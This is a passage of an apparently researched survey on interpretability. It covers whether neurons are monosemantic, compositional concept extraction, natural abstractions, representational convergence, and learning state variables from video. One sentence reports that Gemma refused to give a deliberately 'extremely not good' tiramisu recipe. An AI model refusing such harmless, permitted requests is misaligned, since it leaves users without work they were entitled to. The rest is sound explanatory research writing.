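A dictionary has to be learned, and the result can depend on the random seed. A trained model's neurons are already there, so two teams that study the same model study the same neurons, though training the model again from a new seed would produce different ones. There is also a mathematical reason to treat neurons as special. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own number, so rotating the numbers before that step generally changes the output. If the network consisted only of weighted sums, we could rotate the activations in one layer and undo the rotation in the next without changing the output.

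Several groups revisited neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. MLPs are the blocks between the attention layers that process each word's activations separately. They used these neurons to trace circuits, the chains of components that cause a particular output.

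Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped make the case for polysemantic neurons in 2020, made the broadest claim in October. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, the famous neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes, which occur both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron recovers it from them.

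Cammarata's alternative, recursive generalisation, is that a neuron branches out during training from its first meaning into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's final set of meanings looks arbitrary to someone who has not seen the steps in between.

If a network is short of neurons, superposition predicts that it will represent chess and cooking with the same neuron because they rarely occur together, while Cammarata's account predicts that it will merge similar things, such as chess and draughts. Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Ordinary improvements to the architecture,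 without changing the network's size or training data, also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary and the essay reporting it a working hypothesis, and warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

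In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% figure. The older figure was for GPT-2 XL, an earlier model. For that same model, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error with 500 neurons is only about two percentage points. The estimate depends far more on how strictly "one main meaning" is judged, and that standard changed along with the tools.

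Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic. The objection has force because almost any two things have something in common, so a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list. A description is more convincing when it predicts something its author did not already know.

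### Can descriptions predict what neurons do?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each one. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else and even a vague description would rule it out.

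Two other tests were harder. In one, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Success is good evidence that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly.

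The results for weak activations are less clear. Tigges and colleagues argue that these activations hardly matter, because switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether this sparsity holds across 23 open models, counting how many neurons each needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token grew about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons. Each neuron in a large model may therefore be easier to name, but explaining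 a prediction involves more of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what neurons do instead of what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running list of numbers that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors by the concepts they contribute to the model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

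- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.
- Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but it has one clear effect on the output. This helps explain why researchers disagreed so much about the same kind of neuron. The example also shows that the 1% figure implies little about human concepts, because "the next word is John" is easy to understand but does not distinguish between two people who share a name.

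The 2026 work weakens the claim that neurons are too mixed to interpret, and gives some support to the hope that training on prediction alone produces interpretable parts. It does not yet show that interpreting the parts is enough to understand the whole network. In the Hindustan Times report, Nanda also worries that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, since a neuron with an innocent description might play a different role in combination with others.

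### Do the extracted concepts combine?

Most of this research judges concepts one at a time. A compositional representation also needs them to combine correctly, so that the variables for "red" and "sphere" together describe a red sphere. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested this using the simplest possible rule. If $R(c)$ is the vector for concept $c$, the representation is compositional when

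$$R(c_i \cup c_j) = w_i R(c_i) + w_j R(c_j)$$

for some positive weights $w_i$ and $w_j$. In words, the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts.

Concepts can fail to combine even when each one identifies its own examples perfectly. For example, four objects might lie in a plane, with colour on the horizontal axis and shape on the vertical: the red sphere at $(1, 1)$, the red cube at $(1, -1)$, the blue sphere at $(-1, 1)$ and the blue cube at $(-1, -1)$. An extraction method might find the tilted directions $(1, 0.8)$ for "red" and $(-0.8, 1)$ for "sphere". Multiplying and adding as before gives these scores.

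| Object | "Red" | "Sphere" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Red cube | 0.2 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Blue sphere | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Blue cube | −1.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

Every red object has a positive score for "red" and every blue object a negative one, and the "sphere" score separates spheres from other objects just as well. But the sum of the two scores is nearly the same for a red sphere and a blue sphere. With the correct directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the sum would be 2 for the red sphere and 0 for the blue one.

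Stein and colleagues first checked whether CLIP, the network that matches images with text, itself represents concepts additively. They used labelled images to average its vectors for all red objects, all spheres, all red spheres and so on. Concepts from different attributes, such as red and sphere, were roughly at right angles, but concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not. The second result is partly arithmetic, because they subtracted the overall average first. If three colours are equally common, their vectors must then add up to zero, which three vectors at right angles can't do.

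Existing extraction methods enforced at most one of these patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, puts all concepts at right angles to each other, including red and blue. Clustering and dictionary learning allow any angles, so they don't ensure that colour concepts are at right angles to shape concepts.

Their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for a whole attribute at a time.

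1. It picks a small subspace at random and groups the data within it into clusters, which become the candidate concepts.
2. It adjusts the subspace so that the clusters separate more clearly, clusters the data again, and repeats until nothing changes.
3. It saves the clusters as the concepts of one attribute, removes that subspace from the data, and starts again on what is left.

Concepts in the same subspace can have any angle between them, while those in different subspaces are always at right angles. The method needs no labels, but someone has to choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces.

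Stein and colleagues measured composition by training a linear model to detect each combination of concepts from the scores of the separate concepts. The table gives the model's mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. The three data sets contain simple solids, birds labelled by colour and size, and statements labelled by topic and truth.

| Source of the concepts | Solids | Birds | Statements |
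|---|---|---|---|
| Averages based on labels | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Clustering (ACE) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Random directions | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE matches the labelled averages on the simple solids, but three older methods score slightly higher on birds, and the clustering method scores slightly higher on statements. Stein and colleagues also report that CCE's concepts improved accuracy on four classification tasks, so they may be useful in other ways. On this measure, though, CCE falls about as far short of the labelled averages for birds as the older methods do. The first row suggests that CLIP contains more compositional structure than any of these methods can find without labels.

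Requiring subspaces to be orthogonal may be a mistake when the factors in a data set are correlated. If most large birds in a collection are also dark, the average activations for "large" and "dark" will point in similar directions, and removing one subspace will remove part of the other. Correlated factors caused the same problem for disentanglement, though there the starting point was pixels rather than a network's activations.

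### When concepts appear during training

The methods described so far examine a network after training. Park, Okawa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), followed image generators during training to see when concepts appear. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on images of simple objects that varied in properties such as colour and size. Each image came with a description of these properties, and some combinations of properties were left out of the training data. For example, a model might see large red, large blue and small red objects but never a small blue one.

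At regular intervals, the researchers prompted the model for the missing combination and plotted the colour and size of what it generated. At first the results moved towards a combination from the training data, as if part of the prompt had no effect. Then they turned sharply towards the correct combination.

At about the time of this turn, the model could draw the missing combination if the researchers intervened on its internal activations, but not yet from an ordinary prompt. It had learned to control colour and size separately before it learned to connect the prompt to that ability. A test that used only prompts would have made the model appear to learn the concept later than it did.

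Park and colleagues also found that the order in which a model learns concepts depends on the data. The model learns a concept sooner if changing it makes a larger difference to the images, which they call a stronger concept signal. For example, it learns colour earlier when the two colours are more different. A network trained on raw images may therefore learn variables in an order that reflects how many pixels they affect, not how much they matter to people.

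These experiments used small artificial data sets, and Park and colleagues offer the general claim about hidden abilities as a hypothesis. Every prompt also stated the object's properties as separate inputs, which helped the models. The study shows that a network can have a usable variable before its ordinary behaviour reveals it, but the researchers had already specified which variables to look for.

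## Would variables learned without supervision be human concepts?

When Park and colleagues tracked their image generators during training, they knew they were looking for colour and size. A method that finds variables without supervision may find some that nobody has a word for. This can happen even if the method works perfectly, because the factors that produced the data need not be the ones people use to describe the data.

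### The right factors in unfamiliar coordinates

Gamella and colleagues tested causal methods on a light tunnel whose true factors included the brightness of a red, a green and a blue light. A person looking at the mixed light would more naturally describe its hue, how pale it is and how bright it is. The table gives both descriptions for three lights. The red, green and blue values run from 0 to 255. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and lower saturation means a paler colour.

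| Light | Red | Green | Blue | Hue | Saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 200 | 100 | 0 | 30° | 100% | 78% |
| Dim orange | 100 | 50 | 0 | 30° | 100% | 39% |
| Pink | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0° | 50% | 78% |

We can calculate either description from the other, so neither contains more information. Dimming the orange light changes two numbers in the first description but only one in the second, while adding blue light changes one in the first and two in the second. So the description that looks disentangled depends on what changes in the data. If an engineer adjusts one light at a time, a method that learns from pairs of images should find the first. If someone turns a dimmer that controls all three lights, brightness becomes the simpler variable. A third system, CIELAB, describes a colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and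 yellow. Its designers wanted distances between colours to match the differences people see, but few people outside design and printing would recognise its numbers.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives two more examples. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that help produce an image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. People instead use the concept of "redness", which is not one of those causes. A perfect causal model of the apple might have variables for those processes but not for redness.

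### Why a learner need not divide the world as people do

Two philosophical arguments suggest that no set of concepts is right in itself. The first is the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969. According to the theorem, any two different objects share as many properties as any other two, if every possible property counts equally.

A property can be treated as the set of objects that have it. For three objects, such as a red cube (A), a slightly darker red cube (B) and a blue sphere (C), there are eight such sets, from the empty set to the set of all three.

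| Pair | Properties that both objects have |
|---|---|
| The two cubes | {A, B} and {A, B, C} |
| Lighter cube and sphere | {A, C} and {A, B, C} |
| Darker cube and sphere | {B, C} and {A, B, C} |

Every pair shares two properties, so the cubes are no more alike than a cube and the sphere. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties. Excluding {B, C} because it only means "not the lighter cube" already ranks some properties above others, and without a ranking no two objects are more alike than any other two. With a ranking that gives stripes enough weight, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse.

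The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about prediction in 1955. He invented the word "grue" for things that are examined before a certain future date and are green, or are not examined before then and are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

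Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Suppose a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is grue with the two colours swapped. Its speakers would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so to them "green" would seem artificial. The same is true of the mixtures $u$ and $v$ of an object's size $s$ and brightness $b$. Since $s = (u+v)/\sqrt2$, size is a mixture for a model that starts from $u$ and $v$.

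Both arguments are about learners with no inductive biases, but real networks have strong ones. For example, a network can detect green from pixels alone but would need a clock to detect grue. The arguments therefore show that any agreement between mach
 and human concepts must come from the data or from biases that machines and people share, but they don't show that machines will form strange concepts.

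Human concepts depend on bodies, purposes and tools, which gives more specific reasons to doubt that the preferences match. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, which is why cameras record red, green and blue, but many birds have four. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although sometimes it does not exist. The same commenter mentions that owning land under American property law meant controlling the air above it to an indefinite height, until aircraft made that concept inconvenient and the law changed.

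Another commenter adds that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. If people with nearly identical brains can differ this much in their concepts, a machine with a different design and purpose might differ more.

### Concepts that many minds should share

Wentworth expects much more agreement. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, very little of a system's detail matters far away from it, and the short summary of what does matter is usually a concept that people already have. For example, when balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon wipes out all information about their exact positions and speeds, except what the collisions conserve. Any kind of mind that wants to predict the box's later behaviour therefore needs its total energy, its volume and the number of balls.

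The post divides the hypothesis into three claims and proposes a test for each.

| Claim | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| A short summary contains everything about a system that matters far away | Simulate a realistic system in detail and count the dimensions of the information that travels far |
| These summaries are the concepts people use | See whether people recognise the summaries that come out of the simulation |
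| Many kinds of learner arrive at the same summaries | Train various models on a system whose summaries the researchers know, and look for them inside |

Only the second claim is about human concepts, and it could fail even if the other two were true.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem related to the third. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may use different latent variables. Each learner's latent variable $\Lambda$ must fully explain why the observations are related:

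$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A second condition, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines the variable, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for two separate parts of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either part, and once we know it, measuring the molecules in one part doesn't help us predict those in the other.

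The theorem states that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can be certain that it is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. The argument is short:

1. Everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common passes through Bob's variable, because of mediation.
2. Each observation alone determines Alice's variable, so the observations have it in common, and Bob's variable must contain it.
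3. Conversely, Bob could simply use $X_1$ as his latent variable, or $X_2$. For Alice's guarantee to cover these cases, each observation alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Unless the bias is close to one half, the two batches will almost always agree on whether most flips were heads, so "mostly heads" nearly satisfies redundancy, and anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always work out whether most flips were heads.

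This is a serious answer to Goodman, because it gives a reason outside any language for preferring some variables. But the theorem guarantees only that Bob could calculate the temperature, and a Bob who stores the position of every molecule could do that without having a variable for temperature. The theorem also doesn't determine which coordinates to use within a natural latent. If two photographs show the same object under the same lamp from different angles, its size and brightness together may form a natural latent, but then $u$ and $v$ together do too. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

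It is also uncertain how many human concepts are natural in this sense. One commenter on the 2021 post finds it plausible that the concept of a tree is natural, but less plausible for justice, which depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. A reply accepts that different people need different concepts, and that islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but argues that natural concepts are discrete, with nothing in between, so two people who both have a concept of snow must have the same one. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. Colour is a difficult case for this argument, because hue varies continuously and languages divide it in different places. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue.

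### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a similar claim about neural networks and supports it with measurements. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that this is likely because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks are biased toward simple solutions.

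To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues list each item's nearest neighbours in both and calculate the share of neighbours that the lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a set of test tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, as measured on Wikipedia images and their captions. However, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the lists shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. This is still far above chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

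They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. There, a network trained to tell which observations occur together learns vectors $f(a)$ whose products are

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%, they co-occur twice as often as chance would produce, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. If every kind of observation preserves all information about the world, images and text have the same statistics and lead to the same inner products. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information. For example, text cannot fully convey a solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

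"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" makes its most direct comparison with people using colour. It arranges colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, and separately by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly match CIELAB, a colour system built around human perception. The language models' match is striking because they were trained only on text, though that text was written by people who had seen colours.

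But even complete convergence of this kind would not give networks human variables. The products $\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$, which measure similarity, stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together, so a network that uses size and brightness would count as identical to one that uses $u$ and $v$, even though they have no variable in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Networks with more dimensions look more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images. They took the score $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time and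 rescaled the real score $s$ as

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

They then retested 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
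| Procrustes distance | The overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Models therefore increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that they agree on distances or on the arrangement as a whole. Videos and text gave the same pattern. They call the weaker claim, that models increasingly agree on neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question.

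Other researchers accept that networks agree but dispute what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that networks share a model of the statistics of their observations, possibly including spurious correlations. This interpretation seems to fit the evidence best, because the networks in these tests learned from photographs and text that people produced.

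Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which networks' measures of image similarity agree with people's judgments. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the common representation, whatever makes models converge, such as size or better training, should also make them more similar to brains.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

Games are a better test of what a machine learns without human examples. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) review what researchers have found inside such programs in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Some studies found variables that correlate with human chess concepts, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for teachable concepts beyond human knowledge, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world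 championship titles.

This supports both sides. A program that never saw a human game arrived at some of the concepts that players had developed over centuries, as Wentworth would predict. It also had useful concepts that the best players lacked. People could learn those concepts, but the researchers had selected them for that reason, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for agreement, because people and programs play by the same rules and with the same goal.

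### Human choices in unlabelled data

Few vision or language models learn as independently of people as AlphaZero did. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that image models trained without labels still receive human supervision, and describes several ways this happens.

Photographers decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle. In a web search for "tiger", most pictures show the animal centred and in a typical pose, and in a search for "cup", many of the cups have their handles on the right. People then decide which pictures belong in a data set. ImageNet, for example, organises its photographs around the categories of WordNet, a database of English word meanings. A network trained on those photographs without their labels still learns from people's choice of which pictures to include.

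The training task adds further assumptions. In contrastive learning on images, a network usually learns to match altered copies of one image, such as crops or mirror images. This assumes each photograph shows one main thing that survives the alterations, which suits a picture of a single dog but not a crowded street or a microscope slide. People also have to choose the alterations, and mirroring, which is harmless for a photograph of a dog, can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

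Lao supports the argument with results from the DINO family of vision models, whose features helped the slot model DINOSAUR find objects in photographs. On ImageNet classification, DINO models improved with more training images as long as those images centred on objects. Performance fell when the larger data set included more generic images. Lao concludes that the method depends on how people framed the pictures. This is reasonable, but the test also uses photographs centred on objects, so performance may have fallen partly because the training images had become less like the test images.

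Lao and assistants checked by hand all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. They recorded whether each method relied on a pretrained network that was not part of the paper's own contribution. A steadily growing share did, and a few families of networks, including DINO and CLIP, accounted for much of it. CLIP was trained on captions, so a method that uses it can be called unsupervised and still depend on a great deal of human language. Meanwhile, the proportion of CVPR papers with "unsupervised" in their titles fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025.

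Lao considers four objections:

- **Every method involves human choices, so the distinction is only about words.** Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, but sees this as a reason to state the assumptions.
- **Using regularities in web images is sensible when they match the intended use.** Lao agrees again, and asks only that researchers say which regularities they rely on.
- **Performance matters more than categories.** Lao answers that without knowing the assumptions, nobody can tell where a method will stop working.
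- **More attention to assumptions could fragment the field.** Lao expects the reverse, since researchers could compare each method with others that assume as much.

Lao also points out that some assumptions do not come from human taste. Geometry constrains how depth appears in images, and objects that move independently are separate regardless of who observes them. If a network learns its variables from these regularities, it is more plausible that it found them in the world.

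Hidden supervision makes a model more likely to learn human variables. One commenter on Wentworth's post is optimistic for this reason, arguing that training a model to predict English captions favors describing pictures in English terms. But if such a model does form human variables, that is weak evidence that they would appear without human input. So models trained on captions or web text cannot settle whether Tull and colleagues were right to doubt this.

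### When does a variable match a person's concept?

Marconato and colleagues propose a definition that separates matching from disentanglement. Imagine a person with one knob for each of their concepts and a display of the model's variables. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable, and no other knob moves it, the person can safely call that variable "size". For true factors $G$ that a person understands, each learned variable $M_j$ must have the form

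$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out a single factor and $N_j$ is independent noise. There are two conditions. First, $M_j$ must not react to any other factor, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. Second, the average of $M_j$ must always rise, or always fall, as the factor increases.

The second condition excludes codes that contain the right information in a confusing order. A variable that represented sizes of 10, 11 and 12 cm as 3, 1 and 2 would depend only on size, but a person couldn't predict how it would respond to a larger cube. A continuous, reversible function of a single number always rises or always falls, so when the theorems recover a continuous factor up to such a function, the recovered variable automatically meets this condition.

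The difficulty is greater when the person's concepts are not the true factors. The definition still applies, with the person's concepts in place of $G$. In the light tunnel, a variable for the red light is perfectly disentangled with respect to the lights. But for a person who thinks in hue, saturation and brightness, adjusting only the brightness changes the variables for all the lights that are on, so the red variable fails the first condition. Marconato and colleagues also consider concepts that separate only into blocks. By that looser standard, the three light variables as a group could match the person's three colour concepts.

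Under this definition, whether a variable is a human concept depends on the person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but a patient would not understand it. So even if a model learns its variables without supervision, testing whether they match a person's concepts requires examples of that person's concepts.

Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation of a model by the number of bits needed to write it down, including the bits needed to match the model's parts to a reader's concepts. They derive a condition, which depends on the reader, under which a shorter description of the parts also lowers this total. When the condition holds, a computer can make the model easier to explain by compressing the model's description without human help.

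### New words for machine concepts

If some machine concepts match none of ours, people could learn them, as the grandmasters did. Hewitt and colleagues recommend this as the general approach to understanding AI. They assume that humans and machines divide the world differently, even where a concept looks the same. When researchers find a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it a "sentiment neuron", the familiar name hides how it differs from human sentiment. A new word would remind people of the difference, and they could combine it with ordinary words in a sentence.

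They also argue against the view that larger models will close the gap by themselves. They say machines that surpass people will widen it, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. This doesn't quite follow, since a machine can outperform people while using familiar concepts, as a pocket calculator does. The chess study is better evidence for their position.

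The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the word comes to stand for the difference between them.

Two experiments taught the model Gemma new words for human concepts. One word made it follow instructions about length more often, and the other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten uniformly random guesses would find it 69% of the time. With the word for variety in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more, and it found the number in far fewer attempts.

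A third experiment went in the other direction and created a word for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written to be "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to answers written to be "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused to give one, which fits the low scores it often gave to its own refusals. This reveals something about the model's standards, but the difference in scores is modest, and "a good answer" is already a familiar concept. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it.

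In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the model in the same way as the new word, but people do not find the connection intuitive. Asking a model to name its own variables is therefore risky, because it may answer with an ordinary English word that does not have its usual meaning for the model.

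## Can the interactions between variables be learned as well?

A model may learn variables that people recognise as the positions and speeds of a cube and a sphere, but these are not enough to predict what happens when the two collide. If the cube slides at 20 cm per second into a resting sphere of the same mass, it may stop and send the sphere off at 20 cm per second. If both are made of soft clay, they may stick together and move on at 10 cm per second. The positions and speeds before the collision are the same in both cases, so the model also needs the rule that relates them to the speeds afterwards. An arrow in a causal graph would show that the cube's speed affects the sphere's, but not how.

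People can supply all or part of a rule for how variables interact, or a machine can learn it. The approaches in this section differ in how much of the rule the machine learns.

| Approach | What people supply | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| State variables from video | The assumption that a few variables determine what happens next | How many variables there are, their values, and a network that predicts how they change |
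| Equation discovery | A list of terms that may appear in the equation | The variables and the equation |
| Rules over learned symbols | The rules | Which images each symbol stands for |
| Text circuits | The wiring, which comes from grammar | What each box does |
| Context modules | Data sorted by which concept someone changed | The concepts and the strength of their effects on one another |

### Counting the variables in a video

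In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) collected videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire, and used very little else to estimate how many variables each system needs. One frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two variables, angle and angular velocity, fully describe a swinging pendulum. A single frame does not show how fast the pendulum is moving, so the method takes frames in pairs.

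1. A network compresses each pair of frames into a code and predicts the next pair from it. This code is still much longer than necessary.
2. An algorithm estimates how many dimensions the codes really occupy by counting neighbours. If the codes lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance $r$ of any code grows in proportion to $r^d$.
3. A second autoencoder compresses the codes into that number of variables.

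Giving the first network such a short code from the start did not work, because training failed to converge.

A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, needs four variables. Columbia Engineering's announcement (2022) gives the estimate as 4.7. With four variables, doubling the distance should give 16 times as many neighbours, while 4.7 corresponds to about 26 times. Chen and colleagues round their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding gives the right answer here, but it relies on knowledge of physics, and the paper describes the method as needing no prior knowledge. The program also returned 8 variables for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers.

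The variables were hard to interpret. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two did not closely match velocities, energies or any of the combinations of known quantities that the researchers tried. A small network trained on labelled examples could recover the angles from the four variables with an error of about 10 degrees, but its errors for the angular velocities were 88 and 127 degrees per second. The four variables therefore contained much of the information, but it was mixed together.

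Restarting the program gave the same number of variables but a different set each time. Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, suggested there may be other ways to describe the universe. A simpler explanation is that, as with an ordinary autoencoder, nothing in the training favours one set over another.

In a sequel, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, required the variables to change smoothly over time. They then trained a network $\hat F$ to give the variables' rates of change:

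$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \hat F(V).$$

This network represents the interactions, and people can calculate with it even though they can't read it as a formula. Solving $\hat F(V) = 0$ finds the states in which nothing moves, and the decoder can draw them. For a pendulum, one of these is the arm hanging straight down. Huang and colleagues also estimated how fast a pendulum swings when nudged from that position. For a fluid flowing past a cylinder, they found three variables, which agrees with earlier mathematical work. Rounding to an even number would have ruled this out. They treat such results as starting points that scientists still have to verify.

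Real videos also contain movement unrelated to the system. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attention-based network that learns to ignore moving backgrounds and other distractions.

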